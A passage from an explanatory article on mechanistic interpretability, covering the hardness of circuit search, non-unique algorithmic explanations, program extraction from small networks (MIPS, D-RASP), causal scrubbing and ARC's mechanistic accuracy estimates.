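| Does removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does copying at most k neurons' values from another input carry over that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
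| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Fast | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The first question is even harder when the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because just checking a proposed circuit may require comparing the two on all of them. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

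Settling for an approximate answer doesn't generally help. If P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues also show that the search stays hard, in the sense used in parameterized complexity, when the circuit is small. That result is less secure because it needs a stronger conjecture, that the problem classes FPT and W[1] differ.

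A weaker goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and has at least one neuron known to be essential. Researchers can find one quickly by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. But the circuit may still contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which tests components one by one and removes those with little effect, works as well as it does because it solves this easier problem. In a program-level hypothesis, the extra neurons would appear as extra code, which a reader could mistake for part of the algorithm.

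These are all worst-case results. The network in the proof can encode any pattern of acquaintances, including ones that are very hard to search, while training may produce networks that are easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The short programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers are some evidence for it, though nobody has proved those programs are the shortest. The results carry over to language models when researchers search for circuits neuron by neuron, since transformers contain MLPs. They don't directly cover searches over whole attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has only 144.

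### Several algorithms that fit one network

Suppose that a search succeeds and the resulting algorithm passes every test. Another algorithm may pass the same tests. Take a small network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Its hidden layer holds each number in a separate unit, and its output unit adds all three in one step. Now consider two algorithms:

```
Algorithm 1:  s = a + b;  output = s + c
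Algorithm 2:  s = b + c;  output = a + s
```

Both always give the right output, so researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on 2, 3 and 4, then replace some hidden values with those from a run on 10, 20 and 30.

| Values replaced | Network's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First two units | 10 + 20 + 4 = 34 | Algorithm 1, with s = 30: 34 |
| Last two units | 2 + 20 + 30 = 52 | Algorithm 2, with s = 50: 52 |

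Each algorithm passes its own test for any numbers the researchers choose, even though the network doesn't compute a + b or b + c as a separate step. In the tests, the first two units together behave as the variable s in Algorithm 1 should, and the last two behave as s in Algorithm 2 should, so the results are no reason to prefer either algorithm.

The problem extends beyond addition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that one algorithm may fit several circuits in a network and one circuit may fit several algorithms. In research on language models, different methods of analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes.

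Uniqueness fails more completely if researchers may choose any alignment map, the rule that connects the network's internal values to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, with no restriction on these maps, almost any algorithm can fit a network, because a complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation. If a hidden layer has a different set of values for every input, those values identify the input, and a sufficiently powerful map can calculate any variable from them. A perfect result would then show only that the layer had kept the information, not that the network used it in the way the algorithm describes.

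### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers could restrict the maps. Requiring every variable to occupy a single unit would correctly reject both algorithms in the adding network. But trained networks often spread one variable over many units, so the same rule would also reject correct algorithms. A common compromise is to allow only linear maps, which form weighted sums of units. Both algorithms would still pass, because a + b and b + c are weighted sums. Any choice of restriction therefore assumes something about how networks store information.

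They could also stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Both addition algorithms predict the network's outputs. That may be enough for forecasting mistakes, but they could no longer claim that the network follows one algorithm's steps rather than another's.

Sun and Toneva propose testing whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and compare it with the expected order, while two count the numbers and look for duplicates. For example, with three numbers, sorting turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3], and counting finds two 2s, so both approaches reject the list. Correct programs of either kind give the same answer on every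 list, so input-output tests can't distinguish them.

Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it that preserved the algorithm. To compare two networks, their method makes a variant of one and checks which of the two has internal values closer to the variant's. If the networks share an algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer to its original, the score is 0. Networks with the same program scored high, networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

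The method could save work on large models, because an explanation of a small network would also apply to any larger one that uses the same algorithm, but someone still has to explain the small network. To make variants of a trained network, researchers must also know which components they can change without affecting the behaviour. For pretrained models, Sun and Toneva took this information from circuits that others had found. Any errors in those circuits, including those caused by the difficulty of the search, carry over to the comparison.

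Preferring the shortest program that matches the network would exclude many needlessly complicated explanations, but it would not decide between the two ways of adding three numbers, because they are equally long. The D-RASP translation ties each variable to a particular path through the network, so researchers have much less freedom to choose an alignment map after seeing the results. They still have to choose how strongly the pruning favours short programs. Huang and colleagues found that different settings can produce different programs, though these were often similar in practice.

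## Programs recovered from small networks trained on one task

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically turned trained networks into code two years before Huang and colleagues did. Their method, MIPS, presented in *Opening the AI black box*, turns small recurrent networks into Python.

### Python from recurrent networks

A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector it updates at each step from the old state and the new item. This resembles a loop in an ordinary program, with the hidden state as its variables.

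For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs it perfectly on test inputs, then collects the network's hidden states. If the states form tight clusters, MIPS labels each cluster with bits, and if they lie on a regular grid, it labels each point with whole numbers. The network's update rule then becomes a table that maps old labels to new ones, and MIPS looks for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

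In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which is enough for two bits. MIPS found these formulas:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry and a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If both digits and the carry are 1, the output digit is 1 and the new carry is 1, as in column addition. Michaud and colleagues also used verification software to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make mistakes on numbers longer than those tested.

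The code's readability depends on how MIPS describes the hidden state. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has seen, the raw code contained updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. MIPS can mix and rescale the dimensions of the hidden state without changing any output. After it did so, the code stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so a perfect program also matches the network on the test inputs. Some extractions failed because noisy hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table. Others failed because the network used continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent, instead of whole numbers. The networks that tracked the most frequent number so far are one example. Michaud and colleagues called the method a modest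 first attempt and left transformers and much larger networks to later work.

### How the D-RASP pipeline works

Huang and colleagues work with transformers, and start from the exact translation into D-RASP. Because that translation can have millions of lines, their software never writes it out in full. It prunes in three rounds, from coarse to fine:

1. It removes connections between whole components, such as the link from one attention head to a later MLP.
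2. It divides the remaining connections into separate paths through the network and removes the paths that don't matter. It also tries to split each MLP into functions that take one variable each.
3. It removes individual `select` lines, each of which compares one pair of variables.

Every connection has a gate, a number that sets the probability of keeping it. Cutting a connection replaces the vector it carried with a constant, so it no longer carries any information about the input. Training adjusts all the gates and constants together to minimise

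(difference between the pruned and original networks' predictions) + λ · (number of connections kept).

A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the network less well. During the same training, the software replaces the input-dependent division in each layer normalisation with multiplication by a fixed number, because the translation requires it. The network's own weights do not change.

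The software then tries to replace the matrices and MLPs in the remaining lines with primitives, which are simple operations from a prepared library. The primitives for `select` include "key equals query" and "key is one position before the query". For MLPs, the library includes an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. The software accepts a replacement only if the program's predictions stay close to the network's. If no primitive is good enough for a matrix, the software pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers and shows the result as a heat map. If none is good enough for an MLP, it shows what the MLP does to a sample of inputs.

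Huang and colleagues run the pruning with many values of λ and choose the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90 percent. They then add the primitives, which can lower the match accuracy. Two of the 22 published programs ended up below the threshold, at 80 and 86 percent.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The networks were built like GPT-2 but were much smaller, with one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer and residual vectors of at most 256 dimensions. For a formal language, the network reads a valid string and predicts at each position which symbols may come next.

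Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. A network shows length generalisation if it stays correct on inputs longer than any it saw in training, which here means getting at least 90 percent of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many network sizes and training settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs, sometimes with a few others.

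| Type of task | Total | Generalised to long inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The eight algorithmic tasks were finding the most frequent character, finding the more common of two bits, doing the same for three interleaved strings, sorting, counting, and three kinds of copying. No network generalised and no extraction succeeded on the other three tasks, which were copying strings with arbitrary repeats, binary addition, and parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is even). The network chosen for addition was right on only half the inputs, even at training lengths, so it may not have had a correct procedure to extract.

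The programs are often very short. On the task of finding the most frequent character, networks with one and four layers both gave three-line programs. The first line averages all the tokens, which gives each character's share of the string. The other two lines use these shares as scores for the output. In "obro", o makes up half the letters, so it gets the highest score.

Some of the nine languages are very easy. In one, every string consists only of 1s, so the next symbol is always another 1 or the end, and the extracted program gives the same output for every input. In two others, the current symbol alone determines what may follow. The programs for these three languages need no attention heads, so they provide little evidence that transformers learn algorithms that combine information from different positions.

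The two methods also succeeded on different tasks. MIPS extracted programs for parity and binary addition, in versions where the network gives an answer at every step, but not for finding the most frequent number. Huang and colleagues had the opposite result. This is probably because a recurrent network can carry one bit from step to step, which is all that parity needs, while an attention head can average over a whole string at once, which gives the share of each character. So whether a network learns a short program for a task seems to depend on its architecture as well as the task.

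### Ten networks per task

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design can turn out differently. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point:

| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 |
| More common bit, three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
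| Counting | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 |

Decompiling usually recovered a program from networks that generalised and not from others, but at least three networks yielded a program without generalising, and three others generalised without yielding one. By contrast, among the chosen algorithmic networks, every network that generalised yielded a program and no other network did.

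The programs varied less than the circuits they came from. On the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning the ten networks left seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program. Different circuits can give the same program because a D-RASP program does not record which layer or head carries out a step.

### A program for nested brackets

One of the formal languages contains strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. The extracted program has four lines:

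```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

Line 1 has an empty list of selectors, so it gives every position so far the same weight. `a1` therefore holds the fractions of those positions that contain opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start of the string. Line 2 is the network's MLP, which turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol. Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 converts each one into a yes or no.

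Huang and colleagues describe line 2 by three rules. Let p be the share of opening brackets, q the share of closing brackets and m the share of the start marker:

- An opening bracket may follow if p − q < 4m.
- A closing bracket may follow if p > q.
- The string may end if p = q.

| String so far | p | q | m | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `((` | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | `(` or `)` |
| `((((` | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | `)` |
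| `(((()` | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | `(` or `)` |
| `(())` | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | `(` or the end |

In the second row, p − q and 4m are both 4/5, so the first rule forbids a fifth opening bracket.

The start marker makes this work for long strings. An average alone doesn't give the number of brackets, because one bracket in ten tokens has the same share as ten in a hundred. But the marker occurs exactly once, so its share is always one divided by the number of tokens. Comparing p − q with 4m is therefore the same as comparing the nesting depth with 4, whatever the string's length. Gao and colleagues' network for closing lists in Python code also averaged over brackets, but it compared the average with a fixed threshold and failed on long lists.

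The rules also suggest that the network should begin to fail as strings get longer. In a string of n tokens, one extra level of nesting changes p − q by only 1/n, so the MLP has to distinguish smaller differences in longer strings. The network was right on every test string of up to 100 tokens and on 98.3 percent of those with 101 to 150 tokens, which fits this prediction but doesn't prove it.

### Where people still read heat maps

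None of the three rules appears in the extracted code. No primitive matched line 2, so the program still contains the MLP, and its match accuracy of 99 percent is therefore for the version with the MLP. Huang and colleagues worked out the rules from a heat map of the MLP's outputs for 11 sample inputs, along with further plots. Testing the rules would require replacing line 2 with them and measuring the match again.

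A person also has to read a matrix to understand the sorting program. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the network writes 4, 9, 10 and 15. At each step, its single attention head attends to numbers slightly larger than the one just written, and an MLP picks the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, the head's attention spreads over many tokens, which causes the MLP to end the list.

The first line of that program contains a matrix with an entry for each pair of 150 numbers, or 22,500 entries. A person would summarise the line as "find the smallest number larger than this one." This pattern is easy to see in a heat map because the entries are highest just to one side of the diagonal. The final program, which uses the full matrix rather than the summary, matches the network on 90 percent of inputs.

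These two programs are typical. Across all the published programs, the software found a primitive for 34 percent of the `select` operations, 30 percent of the `project` operations and 19 percent of the MLP operations. So the pipeline extracts the structure of a program automatically, but people often have to work out what its parts compute. The descriptions they write are hypotheses that the extracted program's match accuracy does not test.

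### Whether failure says more about the network or the method

Huang and colleagues extracted short RASP programs from the networks that generalise but not from the others. They attribute the failures to those networks' rough heuristics, not to their extraction method. The results support an earlier proposal by Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program.

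If this is right, extraction would work for behaviours that a language model has learned in a general form and fail for those it performs unreliably. This would limit the method's use, because people often want an explanation when a model has made a mistake. A program extracted from a reliable network can still predict rare errors, as the bracket rules do, but extraction does not help with a network that has learned only heuristics.

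Part of the link between generalising and decompiling comes from the test itself. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, most of which are longer than the training inputs. A network that fails on long inputs may give erratic outputs, which the program must reproduce. A short program that describes the network perfectly up to 50 tokens would therefore fail the test.

Huang and colleagues tested six networks that were at least 99.4 percent accurate at training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a program to match its network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. These three programs don't explain the networks' mistakes on long inputs, because they don't match the networks on those inputs. For the other three networks, the match was still close to zero after they made layer normalisation linear. High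 accuracy at training lengths therefore doesn't guarantee that this method can decompile a network.

To check whether the simplified layer normalisation explained the failures, Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks again with their original layer normalisation. Most still needed a large share of their connections to match their earlier behaviour, which supports the view that the computation in these networks is more tangled.

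The five languages on which networks generalised but extraction failed are harder to explain this way. All five networks were right on every test string, and layer normalisation was the obstacle in each case. For one of the languages, theory predicts that no program exists in C-RASP, the dialect based on counting, so the failure may well be informative. But a program does exist for another, the language of brackets nested at most three deep. It needs only a 3 in place of the 4 in the first rule, and extraction worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

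The task therefore has a short program, but this network may not use it and may instead use layer normalisation as part of its calculation. D-RASP could still express the result, because it allows any position-by-position function, including layer normalisation. However, the pipeline does not search for such programs, because the paths it keeps separate would merge at every normalisation step. The failure here comes at least partly from a limit of the method.

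A more accurate network does not always have a simpler program. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training on copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. The earlier program used only attention. It found where the last two tokens had occurred before and copied the token that followed. By the end of training, the network was no more accurate, but its program had a variable with an entry for every combination of three tokens, which is more than 4,000 entries for 16 symbols.

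A failed extraction is thus some evidence that a network has no short program, but weak evidence when the network performs well. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by running the pipeline on many networks whose programs are already known, such as those that Tracr compiles, and counting how often it fails to recover the program.

### From these networks to language models

Huang and colleagues leave the search for short programs inside language models to future work. Their small networks differ from language models in at least four ways that matter for that search.

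Each network learned a single task, so the inputs for pruning were easy to choose, and everything that remained after pruning served that task. In a language model, the same head may contribute to many behaviours. Researchers could prune a language model on inputs from one behaviour, which Huang and colleagues have not tried, but the resulting program would describe the model only on those inputs.

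The largest vocabulary in the study had 150 numbers and a few special markers, compared with 50,257 tokens in GPT-2. Numbers also have a natural order that words lack. The sorting matrix is readable because its rows and columns are in numerical order, which puts similar entries next to each other. An equally simple pattern among words could be much harder to see.

**Absolute positions.** The translation into D-RASP relies on the separate position vector that these networks, like GPT-2, add to each token's vector. Many newer language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its token's position. These models have no position vector to separate out, and the matrix that compares two tokens changes with the distance between them. Huang and colleagues have not extended the method to such models. This difference may matter less for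 some behaviours, since several of their programs, including those for sorting and for brackets nested four deep, never use positions.

**Linear layer normalisation.** This is the one difference that researchers have already reduced in pretrained language models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the input-dependent division from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing it everywhere at once ruined the models, so they replaced it with division by a fixed number in one place at a time and trained the model a little after each step to let it adjust.

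The next table gives each model's loss on held-out web text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The middle column is for models that had the same amount of extra training but kept their layer normalisation.

| Model | Original | Extra training, layer normalisation kept | Extra training, layer normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
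| GPT-2 medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The gap is small, but training the converted models for longer did not close it. It was much larger on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, where the converted GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss was almost unchanged, so the high average came from a very small number of passages on which the model was extremely confident and wrong. A program that matched this model would have to reproduce those failures too.

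The conversion does let researchers separate the contributions of components exactly. Baroni and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in GPT-2 small directly changes the score of the correct next token, treating the division in layer normalisation as fixed. The estimates were off by about half the true effect on average in the original model, and had zero error in the converted model. A D-RASP translation of an unmodified GPT-2 would rely on a similar simplification, so it could contain large errors.

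The converted models also work somewhat differently inside. In the original GPT-2 medium, certain neurons in the last layer regulate how confident the predictions are, but these neurons have no effect in the converted version. The converted models are overconfident. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using them as stand-ins for the originals. They have not yet applied the method to newer families of language models.

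## Strict tests of explanations, and small networks that still fail them

Whether a program counts as a good explanation of a network depends on the test. Huang and colleagues require the program to match the network's outputs on at least 90 percent of inputs, which leaves the intermediate steps untested and up to 10 percent of inputs unexplained. Stricter tests intervene inside the network or check whether the explanation accounts for the network's errors. Some networks with only a few hundred weights still have no explanation that passes these tests.

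### Why removing a component can mislead

Ablation is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but setting a head's output to zero can harm the model for reasons unrelated to what the head computes. For example, later layers may depend on a vector of roughly the usual size. Ablation can also make an important head look unnecessary, because other parts of the model may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to do this when researchers ablate a layer of attention heads.

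*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The researchers applied these tests to six published circuits. For two circuits, they found that removing 20 percent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

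### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test. Researchers replace a component's output, rather than deleting it, with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement has the usual size and spread but carries no information about the current input. In a single run, the researchers also make every replacement that the hypothesis permits.

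Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and a later component combines the two results. Component C and the third number should be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis permits these swaps:

| Component | Where its value may come from | Example |
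|---|---|---|
| A | Any input whose first number is greater than 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| B | Any input whose second number is greater than 3 | (1, 9, 2) |
| C | Any input | (0, 2, 1) |

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer yes. The test also makes swaps upstream of A. Only the first number should matter to A, so whatever A receives from the other two numbers can come from yet another input. All the swaps together should leave the network's performance unchanged, whereas a swap in an interchange intervention should change the output in a predicted way. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass.

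The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

(baseline loss − loss after the swaps) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A score of 100 percent means the swaps did no harm on average. The baseline varies between experiments, which affects how to read the score.

### Scores for brackets and induction heads

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. The researchers then added claims about how the heads get this information, for example that an earlier head computes the share of opening brackets.

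| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads make these checks | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same three checks, plus how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims | 1.22 | 72% |

The original network had a loss of 0.0003, and the baseline was 4.30, the loss after shuffling the correct labels. That baseline is very high because the network gives nearly all the probability to one answer, so a mismatched label produces a large loss. About 26 percent of the test strings were balanced. A model that gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent for every string would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the full hypothesis. The hypothesis still has some value, since the network classified 82 percent of strings correctly after the swaps, compared with 74 percent for always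 answering "unbalanced". A single run could mix values from up to 51 inputs, which lets small inaccuracies accumulate.

The second test used the induction heads of a two-layer language model without MLPs. The initial hypothesis was essentially the two-line copying program. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the researchers picked text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text. Each hypothesis's score is the share of this difference that it recovered.

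| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only the two-line mechanism matters | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| The heads match on the last three tokens instead of one | 76% |
| Also leave the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token untouched | 91% |
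| Instead treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The last hypothesis scores lower than the one before it but is more informative, because it includes a claim about what the three heads do. Testing the parts separately would have made the first hypothesis look better. When tested separately, its claim about what the heads copy recovered 90 percent, its claim about the stored tokens 79 percent, and its claim about what the heads look up 51 percent.

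These scores come from a test that keeps the network's own weights, rather than replacing the heads with a program, and checks only which information the heads need. So 35 percent shows that the heads use information that the two-line program ignores, and 86 percent doesn't mean that anyone has written down what the heads calculate.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. In the bracket network, an earlier version of the hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket and still recovered 88 percent, because most strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets either pass both versions or fail both. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other.

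Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented under Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he could interpret the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. In a later review, he called the negative results the work's main contribution and wrote that they were one reason the team gave up interpretability research.

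### Explanations as estimates of accuracy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a different test. In January 2026 it released a collection of small recurrent networks and transformers, each with 8 to 1,408 parameters and trained on a simple algorithmic task. The accompanying post, *AlgZoo*, discusses why most of them remain unexplained. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

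For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the network's weights rather than measured on sample inputs. Without studying the weights, a crude estimate for a network that chooses among ten options is 10 percent. A better estimate accounts for what the weights do. A program that solves the task isn't enough to explain the network's performance, because the estimate must also reflect how often the network departs from the program.

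One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling, which estimates accuracy by running the network on random inputs. The sampling estimate improves with more runs. A good mechanistic estimate should have an average squared error no higher than that of sampling for the same amount of computing.

The other way is surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on and the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

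| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be false as true, so each "true" adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise to about 0.415 bits per output. The third explanation removes the surprise, since a statement or its negation is always true. It takes 23 bits because someone has to notice the final OR gate and check 22 matching features in the two halves.

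ARC considers an explanation complete when its total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. The explanation does not have to be a short program. A lookup table is good enough if the network has memorised facts and no explanation has a lower total.

### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x and then y, and gives the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden units. At each step it computes

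h = ReLU(W_hh · previous h + W_hi · new number),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. A last matrix, W_oh, converts the hidden units into a score for each position. The three matrices have 4, 2 and 4 entries.

ARC also found weights by hand, all 1 or −1, that solve the task perfectly. They amount to this program:

```
u = max(0, y - x)
v = max(0, x - y)
answer = "first" if u > v else "second"
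```

For 5 and then 3, u is 0 and v is 2, so the program correctly picks the second number. The trained network works similarly but fails on about one in 13,000 pairs. The program cannot predict this rate, because it fails only when the numbers are equal.

To explain the errors, ARC looked at the difference between the network's two scores. This difference has the form p·x − q·y, where p and q are positive and depend on which of six regions of the plane the pair (x, y) falls in. In four regions, knowing which of p and q is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x = y, where the answer should switch. In those two regions, the network would always be right if p and q were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

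The network therefore switches along a line that is slightly tilted, and it errs on pairs between the two lines. This leaves a thin wedge in each of the two regions, with an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. ARC draws x and y from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate is then the wedges' share of a full circle:

(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

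This is very close to the measured rate. It took a few calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of the four entries of W_hh account for 14 bits, comparing p with q in four regions adds 4, and the near-equality of p and q in the other two regions adds 11 for each region. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make p and q nearly equal.

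Checking every region becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The 32-parameter network handles three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time. For this network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling.

### A network with 432 parameters

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its units approximately compute. Suppose the network has read 4, 9, 7 and 2 so far:

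| Unit | What it approximately holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raises the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-to-last number | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-to-last number | 7 − 2 = 5 |

(All the maxima also include 0.) Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. Unit 1 holds a smaller value than unit 7, so the largest number is the third from last. Adding the latest number back to unit 1 gives 5 + 2 = 7, the second-largest number.

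ARC extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 hidden units, which computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 percent of the time. This shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network solves it that way. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one. Most of the 11 remaining units have dense connections, and approximation errors matter more for the more complicated units.

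The handmade network would still pass a test that compared only outputs. The trained network is right on 95.3 percent of inputs and the handmade one on 99 percent, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 94.3 percent. This would clear the 90 percent threshold without any evidence about the trained network's steps. The handmade network is wrong on only 1 percent of inputs, so it cannot account for most of the trained network's errors.

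ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Running the network a thousand times takes roughly 3 million multiplications and typically gives an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with the same amount of computation, on average over many versions of the network.

Readers have made some progress in replies to the forum version of the post. One found that the activity of four units is described very well by a simple formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. That reader had not looked at ten of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position. Another reader, Keane, sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", then noted which units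 are active at each step. This turns the calculation into a sequence of linear steps that standard methods can analyse. But neither reply contains an accuracy estimate that can compete with sampling, and Keane was unsure whether the analysis answered the challenge.

ARC has had more success with multilayer perceptrons, where its algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. This result holds on average over possible settings of the weights, so it may not hold for a network whose weights have gained an unusual structure through training. One ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of using such structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

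### Whether the standard is too strict

Formal proof would be stricter still, but ARC considers it unworkable for large networks. In a study that ARC supported, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. A proof that checks every input gives the exact accuracy but is very long, while shorter proofs guarantee less. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of the network, even when the interaction hardly matters in practice. A mechanistic estimate, by contrast, may assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

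Even so, ARC's test is stricter than many uses of a program require. Gao and colleagues, for example, could predict their bracket network's failures on long lists without its overall error rate. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that his team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and now judges its work by measurable progress on safety-related tasks.

The choice of networks may also make the results look worse for program-level explanations. ARC's network works with continuous numbers, which MIPS couldn't handle. It always reads exactly ten numbers and gets nearly one answer in twenty wrong. It may rely partly on rough heuristics that no short program captures. But language models probably contain such heuristics too, and they can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers fully understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding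 a language model.

A strict standard matters most for rare but dangerous failures, because an explanation that covers 99 percent of a network's behaviour may miss them. ARC hopes that mechanistic estimates will eventually give the probability of a catastrophic action that has never occurred in testing. The ten-parameter network is a small example, because researchers can calculate from its weights an error rate that a few thousand test runs would probably miss.

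### Why 90 percent of the loss can be very little

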